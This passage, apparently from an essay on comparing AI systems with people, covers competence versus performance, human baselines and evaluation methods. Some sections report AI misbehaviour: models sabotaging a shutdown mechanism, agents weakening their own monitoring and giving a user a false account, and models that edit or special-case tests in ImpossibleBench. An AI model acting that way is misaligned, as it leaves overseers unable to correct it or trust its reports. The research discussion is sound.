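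A different kind of shared failure occurred on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

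An average can't reveal this problem. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs remote help 1 percent of the time. If they need it independently, about ten cars will need help at any moment, and almost never more than 25. If they all need it at the same time, the average is still ten, but a team that can help 25 cars will leave 975 waiting. Some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking one another. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, it may be hard to clear such a jam with a system that treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become obstacles in an earthquake, flood or fire.

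Avoiding 47 serious crashes still spares many people death or lasting injury, and that benefit is just as important when the remaining failures are unfamiliar. Waymo's figures cover the months of both the school-bus fault and the power cut, so the three or so serious crashes in its record already include any that those events caused.

Waymo's record is less informative about failures that many cars share. Millions of ordinary trips provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes, but a thousand cars running the same software in the same power cut are closer to one test than to a thousand. Waymo's 220 million miles include few citywide emergencies, so they can't establish how the fleet would behave in a major earthquake.

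## Competence, performance and fair comparison with people

Comparisons with people can hide a machine's failures, but they can also make a machine look worse than it is. The people may have had clearer instructions, some practice or a pencil and paper, or the test's official answers may be ones that most people would reject. Psychologists who study infants and animals have faced the same problem for decades, and some of their methods can be applied to machines.

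### Knowing something and showing it

*Competence* is an underlying capacity, and *performance* is how it shows on a given occasion under given conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

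Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers had neglected this distinction when they compared people with machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides what they know. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, apparently in surprise.

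A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is much better evidence of a missing capacity than his inability to speak.

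Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison "species-fair": give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The first two approaches produced some of the evidence that people partly share machines' errors on adversarial images. The third changed the interpretation of an experiment in which people and a network identified objects from small patches of photographs. As the patches shrank, the network's accuracy declined gradually, while people's collapsed past a critical size. The experimenters, who had chosen the patches by testing people, concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks don't. When other researchers chose patches by testing the network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

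Firestone also gives an example of a difference that seemed to remain under fair testing. Nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but they did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks chose from the same two answers, and the experimenters had ruled out eyesight as an explanation. They attributed the failure to a fundamental limit of *feedforward* networks, in which information passes in one direction only. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later concluded, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback. Showing in a fair test that nine particular networks lack an ability is not enough to show that every network of the same type must lack it.

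### Anthropocentric bias

*Anthropocentric bias* means denying that a machine has a capacity because it lacks the support or conditions people have, or because it does the task differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers accept that a model can succeed without competence, for instance by memorising the answers, but they tend to treat failure as proof of incompetence. With people, they accept that performance can mislead in both directions, since a student can pass by cheating or fail because of nerves despite knowing the material.

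Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under fair testing conditions, to avoid claiming that a model "knows" things. They use *auxiliary oversight* to mean overlooking the possibility that something other than missing competence caused a failure, and they describe three such causes.

The test may require an extra ability. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or they can skip the question and check whether

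P("Every child has studied") > P("Every child have studied")

where P is the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The question requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar as well as to track it. Millière and Rathkopf report that Hu and Frank (2024) got different and often better results from the direct comparison. Hu and Frank concluded, in the words of their title, that such demands "mask the capabilities of smaller language models". The direct comparison is the better test of sensitivity to grammar. But a teacher who wants a model to correct pupils' sentences needs the explicit judgement, and for that purpose the question is the more relevant test.

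The model may also have too little computation. Asking a language model for an immediate answer is like asking a person to do long division without paper, and many models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this with an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation before it answers. They gave it a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars, in which something "were too big" and the writer had to buy larger jars. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the things that were too big, but with more repetitions and no other change to the model, it switched to "glow sticks".

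Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers have studied this in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A network can develop a general method for these sums while still relying partly on memorised answers, which lower its accuracy on new sums until later training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf reject the objection that such a network's competence is simply fragile, because researchers can isolate the part that works. This is a good reason to say that the network contains a general method, but anyone who uses it before the later training will still get wrong answers.

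The other main kind of bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method that people don't use. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the human one, a difference that is irrelevant if the procedure works on all sums. Deep Blue played excellent chess by a method that no person uses. The network that associated rulers with skin cancer also used a method that no dermatologist would, but its method depended on how people had taken the photographs. In both cases, how widely the method works is what matters, and its resemblance to a person's method is at most a clue to that.

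A critic could say that human cognition is still the obvious yardstick, since language models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they want researchers to use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, and to revise that guide as they learn how the models work.

### Nested sentences and rearranged alphabets

Unequal instructions have made language models look worse than people at grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" and "doors" come in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task.

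Lampinen (2024) repeated the test after adding a few worked examples to the models' prompts. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, and they handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The original gap was therefore largely due to a difference in preparation. A few examples in a prompt aren't equivalent to a training session, so the match is still approximate. Researchers could also equalise the conditions by testing people without training.

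Deciding what counts as an unfair demand is harder when researchers disagree about the ability they are testing. In a *letter-string analogy*, the test-taker sees "abc" change to "abd" and has to change "pqrs" in the same way. The usual answer is "pqrt". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including these. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet and gave the new order in the question. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of a 2025 conference lecture, Mitchell reports that people solved the new versions about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

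Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged versions require counting. To find the letter that follows another in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must track positions, which is trivial for a person looking at the list but difficult for a language model without tools. On this view, the models failed at counting but may still have been competent at analogy.

This explanation is plausible for letter strings. But Lewis and Mitchell also varied digit puzzles and analogies between stories, and in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's. Trouble counting letters can't explain the failures on stories. The dispute also matters less to someone who needs correct answers than to someone who studies reasoning. If a model recognizes an analogy but miscounts positions in the alphabet, its answer is still wrong, although a tool for looking up positions might fix the problem.

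More broadly, Mitchell recommends testing alternative explanations with control experiments, which can expose false successes as well as false failures. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and convinced many experts. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that the horse couldn't answer when it couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reacting to tiny changes in people's expressions.

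### The 2025 dispute over puzzles

One of the most prominent disputes about whether a failure was real concerned *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025). The study tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes

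2^N − 1 moves

so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did about as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models pulled ahead, and beyond a certain difficulty every model's accuracy fell to zero. Giving the models a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely changed the point at which they failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had reached a fundamental limit.

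Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blame the interface instead. The models had to write out every move as text and could not run a program. Khan and colleagues estimate that each move takes about 8 *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and output was typically limited to 64,000 tokens. They also point out that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability p^m.

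The table applies both arguments to different numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the moves | Chance of a perfect solution if each move is 99.99% reliable | Chance if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 90% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 66% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 44% | 0.03% |

A 13-disk solution needs more tokens than the limit allows, so no model could have written it out in full, however well it reasoned. But the limit can't explain failures with 12 disks or fewer, because a 12-disk solution fits even with another 20,000 tokens for reasoning, the top of the range Khan and colleagues cite for moderately complex puzzles. The limit is also irrelevant to Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 440 when N is 20.

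Accumulated errors better explain a collapse at lower numbers of disks. A model that is 99.9 percent reliable on each move would still almost always fail with 12 disks. The failure would then be in execution rather than planning, which fits the finding that a correct procedure didn't help. However, unreliable execution is still a limitation of the model rather than the interface. Accumulated errors also don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they were well below their token limits.

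Khan and colleagues then tried a different puzzle from the study, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes answered that the puzzle was "logically impossible", although it has a solution. When it could run Python code, it solved versions with up to 20 pairs and a four-person boat. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also solved the smaller versions with code. On the largest version, it wrote a program that carried out a bad plan, and it didn't detect that the result broke the rules.

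The interface clearly can cause failures, though access to tools didn't fix everything. The demonstration can't show how many of the original study's failures had this cause, because it consists of a few conversations with two models, and the study's main comparisons used others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are now old.

Shojaee and colleagues did not include a human baseline, which Khan and colleagues criticise. A person who had to write out 8,191 moves without a mistake would probably fail too, or would ask for a computer. A model's failure with 13 disks is therefore poor evidence that it fails in ways people don't. A wrong claim that a small, solvable puzzle is impossible might be better evidence, but people also sometimes give up on puzzles because they wrongly think they are impossible, and only a test of people could show how often.

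### The people behind a human baseline

Critics of AI sometimes compare it with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for this bias of scoring a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The remedy is to measure how people actually perform.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, did this for nine benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $15 an hour. They showed them 30 random items from each benchmark and collected roughly ten responses per item. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence. The researchers converted these ratings into answers and compared them with the benchmarks' official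 ones.

On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. These are the results for seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agreement with the official answers |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony identification | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning (situations that break the ordinary rules of the world) | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
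| Social IQA (typical social situations) | 68% |
| Social support (whether a remark is supportive) | 45% |

On the social support benchmark, random guessing would match the official answers 50 percent of the time. One item asked about the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

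A model that answered all nine benchmarks the way a typical participant does would score about 70 percent and appear to fail on almost a third of the questions. A model that scored 95 percent would look superhuman, but it might only have learned the opinions of whoever wrote the answers. Some disagreements may come from vague questions or careless participants rather than from wrong official answers. But carelessness probably doesn't explain all of them, because many participants were confident in ratings near the middle of the scale, which suggests that these items may have no single correct answer.

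Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because they involve subjective judgement, so the 70 percent figure is not evidence about tests of mathematics or programming. They recommend comparing a model with the whole distribution of human answers. If 60 percent of people find a joke funny, a model that always calls it funny agrees with most people but doesn't reproduce the 60–40 split.

Even on questions with clear answers, a human baseline depends on who took the test and how. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired, so a long session can lower their scores for reasons unrelated to ability. People also bring background knowledge that they can't switch off. A driver looking for pedestrians can also read street signs, which a program trained only to detect pedestrians can't do. Pay may also affect scores, because participants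 who earn a fixed hourly rate have less reason to check their work than professionals whose reputation depends on it. If a model outscores these participants, the gap may reflect their low effort more than their ability.

An average also hides variation between people. Suppose five people score 100 percent on a test and five score 40 percent. Their average is 70 percent, so a model that scores 75 percent counts as "above human level", although half the people scored far higher. When a baseline includes very few people, the result can depend on who was chosen, as it did with the two ImageNet annotators.

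The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, asks developers of AI models to describe the size and qualifications of the human sample, the testing conditions and the resources that participants could use. If developers summarise the human results with anything other than the average or the measure they used for the model, they have to justify the choice. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and describe how they obtained any expert judgement they used in its place.

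*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports by three leading developers with the standard's requirements, although the reports predated the standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### Errors that people and language models share

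Some of language models' errors look quite human. People's judgment of a choice can depend on whether the question presents it positively or negatively, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, cite a similar effect in language models that grade other models' answers. The grading models' verdicts can change when researchers rewrite a question in a logically equivalent negative form. Khan and colleagues compare GPT-4o's bad plan for the river puzzle to the *Einstellung effect*, in which people stick with a familiar approach and overlook a better one. People and models also often agree closely on which sentences are grammatical.

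The resemblance doesn't show that the causes are the same. A model might be sensitive to negative wording because it learned from the writing of people, who are sensitive to it too, or because negative questions are rarer in its training text. The comparison with the Einstellung effect is based on one model's handling of one puzzle.

Ying and colleagues separate *human-level* performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which includes similar errors and uncertainty. In the inference from score to reliability, premise 1 is that a system is human-level. Premise 3 is that its failures follow the same distribution as an expert's, which would make it human-like in its errors. Shared errors support premise 3 for the kinds of input where researchers have found them, but they don't establish it, because a system could share a dozen human biases and still fail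 on many inputs that people find easy. Shared errors can also make the system's work harder to check, since a person may overlook the mistakes that both tend to make.

The distinction between competence and performance affects premise 3 in a different way. The premise concerns how a system behaves, so the probability of a bad failure depends on the conditions c in which people use it:

P(F | S, system, c)

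A failure in a test without tools is weak evidence about a system that always has them, so not every such failure should count against premise 3. But hidden competence supports the premise only if the system can show it under the conditions of use. A hospital whose software gives a model no calculator should care how well the model calculates without one. Lampinen's models needed a few examples to do well, and most users probably wouldn't think to provide them.

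### Reading human motives into failures

Someone can also make a machine seem too human by explaining its failures with human motives. Researchers who study dangerous behaviour in AI systems use words such as "deception", "scheming" and "self-preservation". Gupta and colleagues argue that many of these studies need stronger evidence for what they claim. The same behaviour may have at least four explanations:

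- The instructions were ambiguous, and the model followed one reading of them.
- The model was role-playing, or continuing the kind of story that the prompt suggested.
- Training had rewarded a simple habit, such as finishing the task.
- The model had a goal of its own.

In one experiment, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated in 2025 and found that much of this behaviour, which looks like self-preservation, came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by making clear in the prompt that shutting down takes priority. Models should then comply if they were resisting only to finish the task, but still resist if they were trying to preserve themselves.

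On the role-play view, which Gupta and colleagues trace to Shanahan and others (2023), a model that produces a threat or a lie may be like an actor speaking a villain's lines. Gupta and colleagues tested whether two published lie detectors could tell such performances from real deception. The detectors were *probes*, small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. When given honest uses of false statements, such as sarcasm, answers in the character of a medieval peasant, and translations of a deceptive sentence, the probes often labelled them as deceptive. They therefore seem to respond partly to the style or subject of a text. Role-play can still do harm, because a model with access to real files can delete them while playing a part.

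The measurements can also be unstable. *Emergent misalignment* is misbehaviour across many subjects in a model given extra training on narrow, harmful material. Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in several reasonable ways, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, only on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 percent after harmful training may therefore reflect little more than the effect of unusual training.

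Gupta and colleagues want researchers to say which of three kinds of claim they are making. A *behavioural* claim describes what a model does in a stated setting. A *functional* claim describes what the behaviour leads to, such as users believing something false. A *causal-mechanistic* claim explains why the behaviour happens, and needs experiments that change the supposed cause and rule out alternatives. Gupta and colleagues would accept behavioural evidence as a reason for monitoring or further investigation, but not as proof of intent.

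There is a serious case for describing AI systems in human terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the most effective way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires, an approach he called the *intentional stance* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). A chess player who assumes that a program "wants" to protect its queen will predict its moves much better than one who tries to follow its calculations. Human terms also help researchers decide what to look for and explain risks to policymakers. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this and would keep the terms, provided that each study defines them. "Deception", for instance, could mean false statements that increase a model's reward when it has access to the correct information.

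The shutdown experiment suggests a way to combine the two positions. "It wants to finish the task" and "it wants to survive" both describe the system in human terms, but the first led to better predictions. Someone who uses the intentional stance still needs evidence to choose which motive to attribute. Freire and colleagues also distinguish "as-if" descriptions, which a system's behaviour can justify, from claims that it really has intentions or understanding, which need separate support.

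In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. One of them then gave the user a false account of what it had done. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had noted in July that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Persistence could explain the behavior without any wish to escape supervision, but other explanations remain open.

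The agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they had noticed them. The published facts fit a misreading of the instructions, a trained habit of removing obstacles, or an aim of avoiding oversight. If the agents misread the instructions, an explicit rule to leave monitoring alone should almost eliminate the behaviour. If they had a habit of removing obstacles, they should remove other obstacles just as readily. If they were avoiding oversight, they should sometimes disable monitoring even when it doesn't interfere with the task. Their false account could be an attempt at concealment or a mistaken report of a long series of actions.

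## Evaluation designs that look for non-human failures

A human baseline is appropriate when someone has to choose between a system and a person. A hospital considering replacing one reader of X-rays with software needs to know which makes fewer harmful mistakes, and can find out by giving both the same images under matched conditions. A baseline can also set a minimum standard. A regulator might refuse to license a driverless car that crashes more often than people do on the same roads. Both decisions mostly concern typical inputs, which ordinary use supplies in large numbers.

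A human baseline on typical inputs can't show that a system is safe when an opponent chooses the inputs or when conditions become unfamiliar. KataGo's strength against professionals did not reveal its vulnerability to the cyclic attack. Evaluators who care about such cases have to look for failures, and researchers have developed at least five ways to do so. These tests still use people, but to show whether the system's failures are non-human rather than to compete with it.

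### Publishing results item by item

Every evaluation records each question, the system's response and the response's score, but developers usually publish only the average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should release the full record whenever law and ethics allow. Its research team also built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items.

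With such records, anyone can calculate the share of models that got each item right and the item's *discrimination*, the correlation between models' marks on that item and their marks on the rest of the test. A good item has a clearly positive discrimination. If models that do well elsewhere tend to fail an item, its official answer may be wrong, or it may measure something different from the rest of the test. The team found such items in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark.

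Item records can also show that a whole test measures the wrong thing. bAbI Task 15 is a set of puzzles meant to test deduction. One puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, and an average would have hidden this.

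This method takes little work because the responses already exist and only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared format for this, with a public collection that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. The paper also shows why the record should include the test conditions. LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, depending on the software that ran the test. A 15-point gap could easily put the same model above or below a human baseline.

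Readers can misinterpret item records if they pool results from different conditions or forget that an item's figures depend on which models were tested. They also can't identify non-human failures without people's answers to the same items. Item-level results are optional in Batzner and colleagues' format, so many entries may still contain only averages.

### Deriving tests from how a system was trained

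Item records cover only the questions somebody thought to include. To find new questions, McCoy and colleagues start from the task a system was trained to perform, the examples it learned from, and the kind of computation it can carry out. They compare the method to the study of animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and must find them again months later, so a biologist would expect good spatial memory. They do outperform scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds.

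Evaluators next look for conflicts between how the system was trained and how it is now used. They then write pairs of items that need the same procedure but differ in a feature expected to cause errors. For a model trained to predict text, that feature could be how common the right answer is. GPT-4 correctly counted a string of 30 letters, but it also answered 30 for a string of 29, and the number 30 is much more common in text. It reversed a list of words with 97 percent accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not. Since the procedure is the same in both cases, its difficulty can't explain the gap.

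These results are from 2023, and developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks. The same reasoning suggests testing whether such models learn to pass the checks even when that defeats the purpose of the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour in programming, although it did not present its test as a deduction from training.

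ImpossibleBench takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changes the automated tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the specification implies 2. Models are told to follow the specification and report any faulty test. A program can pass only by violating the specification, so the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version built from real software projects, and 2.9 percent in the equivalent version built from short programming problems. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required.

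This kind of evaluation takes fairly little work to build, since a language model can write the altered checks. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the tasks really are impossible. For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that neither the original solution nor an empty one could pass. They did not test people, though, and programmers under pressure also sometimes write code just to satisfy a check, so the failure may be less specific to machines than it looks.

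Tests derived from training can mislead in two other ways. Evaluators design them to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Evaluators also often guess what the training data contained, and a change in training can make their predictions partly out of date. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason, it did much better than earlier models on many of their tasks but still showed the same patterns.

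### Changing the input without changing the answer

A third method starts with an ordinary question and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the names or an irrelevant detail like the size of the kiwis in a counting problem. Evaluators confirm with people that the right answer is still the same, then count how often the system's answer changes. They don't need to know the right answer, because if the system's two answers differ, at least one must be wrong.

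Testing a model with only random changes to its input can make it look more stable than it is. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested a model that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether someone's human rights were violated. When they reworded one fact at random, the prediction rarely changed, and only in cases that were already close. When they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, the prediction reversed in half of the cases where the model had originally predicted no violation.

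A system that ignored its input would pass a test of this kind, so evaluators also need to make some changes that should alter the answer. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the researchers raised the threshold in a question about whether any publicly reported system would pass a certain score on a code-editing benchmark by June 2025. With the threshold at 90 percent, GPT-5.4 cited results of about 85 percent and still answered yes, on the grounds that progress had been fast. The researchers counted this as an error. The example doesn't show how common this kind of failure is.

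Programs can make thousands of such changes with little effort, but people have to check that a rewording keeps the meaning. False alarms can also arise by chance, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Evaluators should therefore repeat some questions unchanged. When Fluri and colleagues did this with forecasting questions, random variation accounted for less than 20 percent of the large inconsistencies they had found.

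### Checking logic where nobody can mark the answer

Once a system is better than every available expert, nobody may be able to say whether a particular answer is right. People can still check whether several answers fit together. Fluri and colleagues write such a rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where the x's are inputs, f is the system, P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the right answers. For example, P might be "x₂ is the position x₁ with the players' roles swapped", and Q "the two evaluations are equal". If P holds and Q fails, the system is wrong about at least one of the inputs, although the rule can't show which.

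Fluri and colleagues applied four rules to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Evaluations more than 0.25 apart | More than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
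| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' roles | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rates are low, but 0.09 percent of 200,000 boards is 180 boards. Some of the failures occurred in realistic positions. In one from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that reduced its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 percent to zero. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A beginner can understand that rotating a board without pawns changes nothing, but the study didn't test whether strong players follow this rule when they evaluate positions.

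The same approach works for forecasts, which nobody can score until the events have happened. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1, and predicted world records in the 100 metres must not get slower over time. GPT-4 seriously violated the first rule on 10.9 percent of questions and a more complex rule about conditional probabilities on 58.8 percent. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5 denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

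*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) extended this to ten rules and scored violations by the profit a trader could guarantee from them in a particular kind of market. For example, if a forecaster gives each of the two main parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election, a trader could sell it a 60-cent bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

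More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across the forecasters tested, the overall correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlations for individual rules varied much more. A rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions, while the rule about opposites had one of −0.36 on another. Consistency also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, since a forecaster that always answers 50 percent satisfies several of the rules perfectly.

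The most recent results come from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven current models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

Here X is a claim and z is a hidden factor that affects it, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that the source is careful, a 70 percent chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40 percent chance that the claim is true if the source isn't. It should then give the claim a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55 percent. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the models could not adjust their answers to make them consistent.

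GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent. Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings, which revealed a difference between GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose average inconsistency was the same. GLM's inconsistency mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Much of Gemini's remained in every wording, and averaging would not remove that part.

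These questions had known answers, so Potash could check whether inconsistency is a useful warning. In every model, the more inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A user who doesn't know the right answer can still treat a large gap between estimates as a reason to check. The tests cost between $1 and $70 per model.

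An inconsistency proves that there is an error, but not that the error is non-human, because people's probability judgements are inconsistent too. In the *conjunction fallacy*, for example, people rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone.

### Adversarial search with a stated budget and access

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so an evaluator needs about 3/p trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, that is 30,000 trials. An adversarial search instead uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones.

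Fluri and colleagues compared adversarial search with random sampling on rotated and reflected chess boards. The adversarial search repeatedly altered the positions that had produced the largest inconsistencies. It found differences above 0.75 on 0.09 percent of boards, compared with 0.01 percent for random sampling. Because it concentrated on severe differences, it found fewer above 0.05 overall (8.9 percent of boards, compared with 15 percent).

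A report of such a search means little without its conditions. Evaluators should state whether the attacker could see only the system's answers, some of its internal outputs or all of its weights, and how many attempts and how much computing power and expert time the attacker had. They should define success before the search starts. The most useful result is a curve of the success rate at each level of these resources. If the developers then add a defence, the evaluators should search again, because KataGo's defences stopped old attacks but not new ones.

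Besides asking whether a person would avoid the mistake, Tseng and colleagues propose two standards based on computing power. The first compares the computing power needed to train a successful attacker with the amount used to train the system. The second is whether the system can overcome an attack by computing for longer before it acts. A system can do well on one standard and badly on another. For example, a defence might greatly increase the computing power needed to discover an attack but leave the system helpless against anyone who has already discovered one.

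Adversarial search is usually the most expensive of the five methods, and its results can overstate or understate how prone a system is to failure. An attacker's success rate can be higher than the failure rate in ordinary use, while a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was unskilled or had too small a budget.

### Mitchell's principles from the study of infants and animals

Finding a failure doesn't explain it. Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask their subjects to explain themselves either, and in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* Mitchell draws six principles from their work:

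1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other beings and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether an ability is robust.
4. Investigate how the system arrives at its answers.
5. Separate competence from performance.
6. Analyse the types of error, and take negative results seriously.

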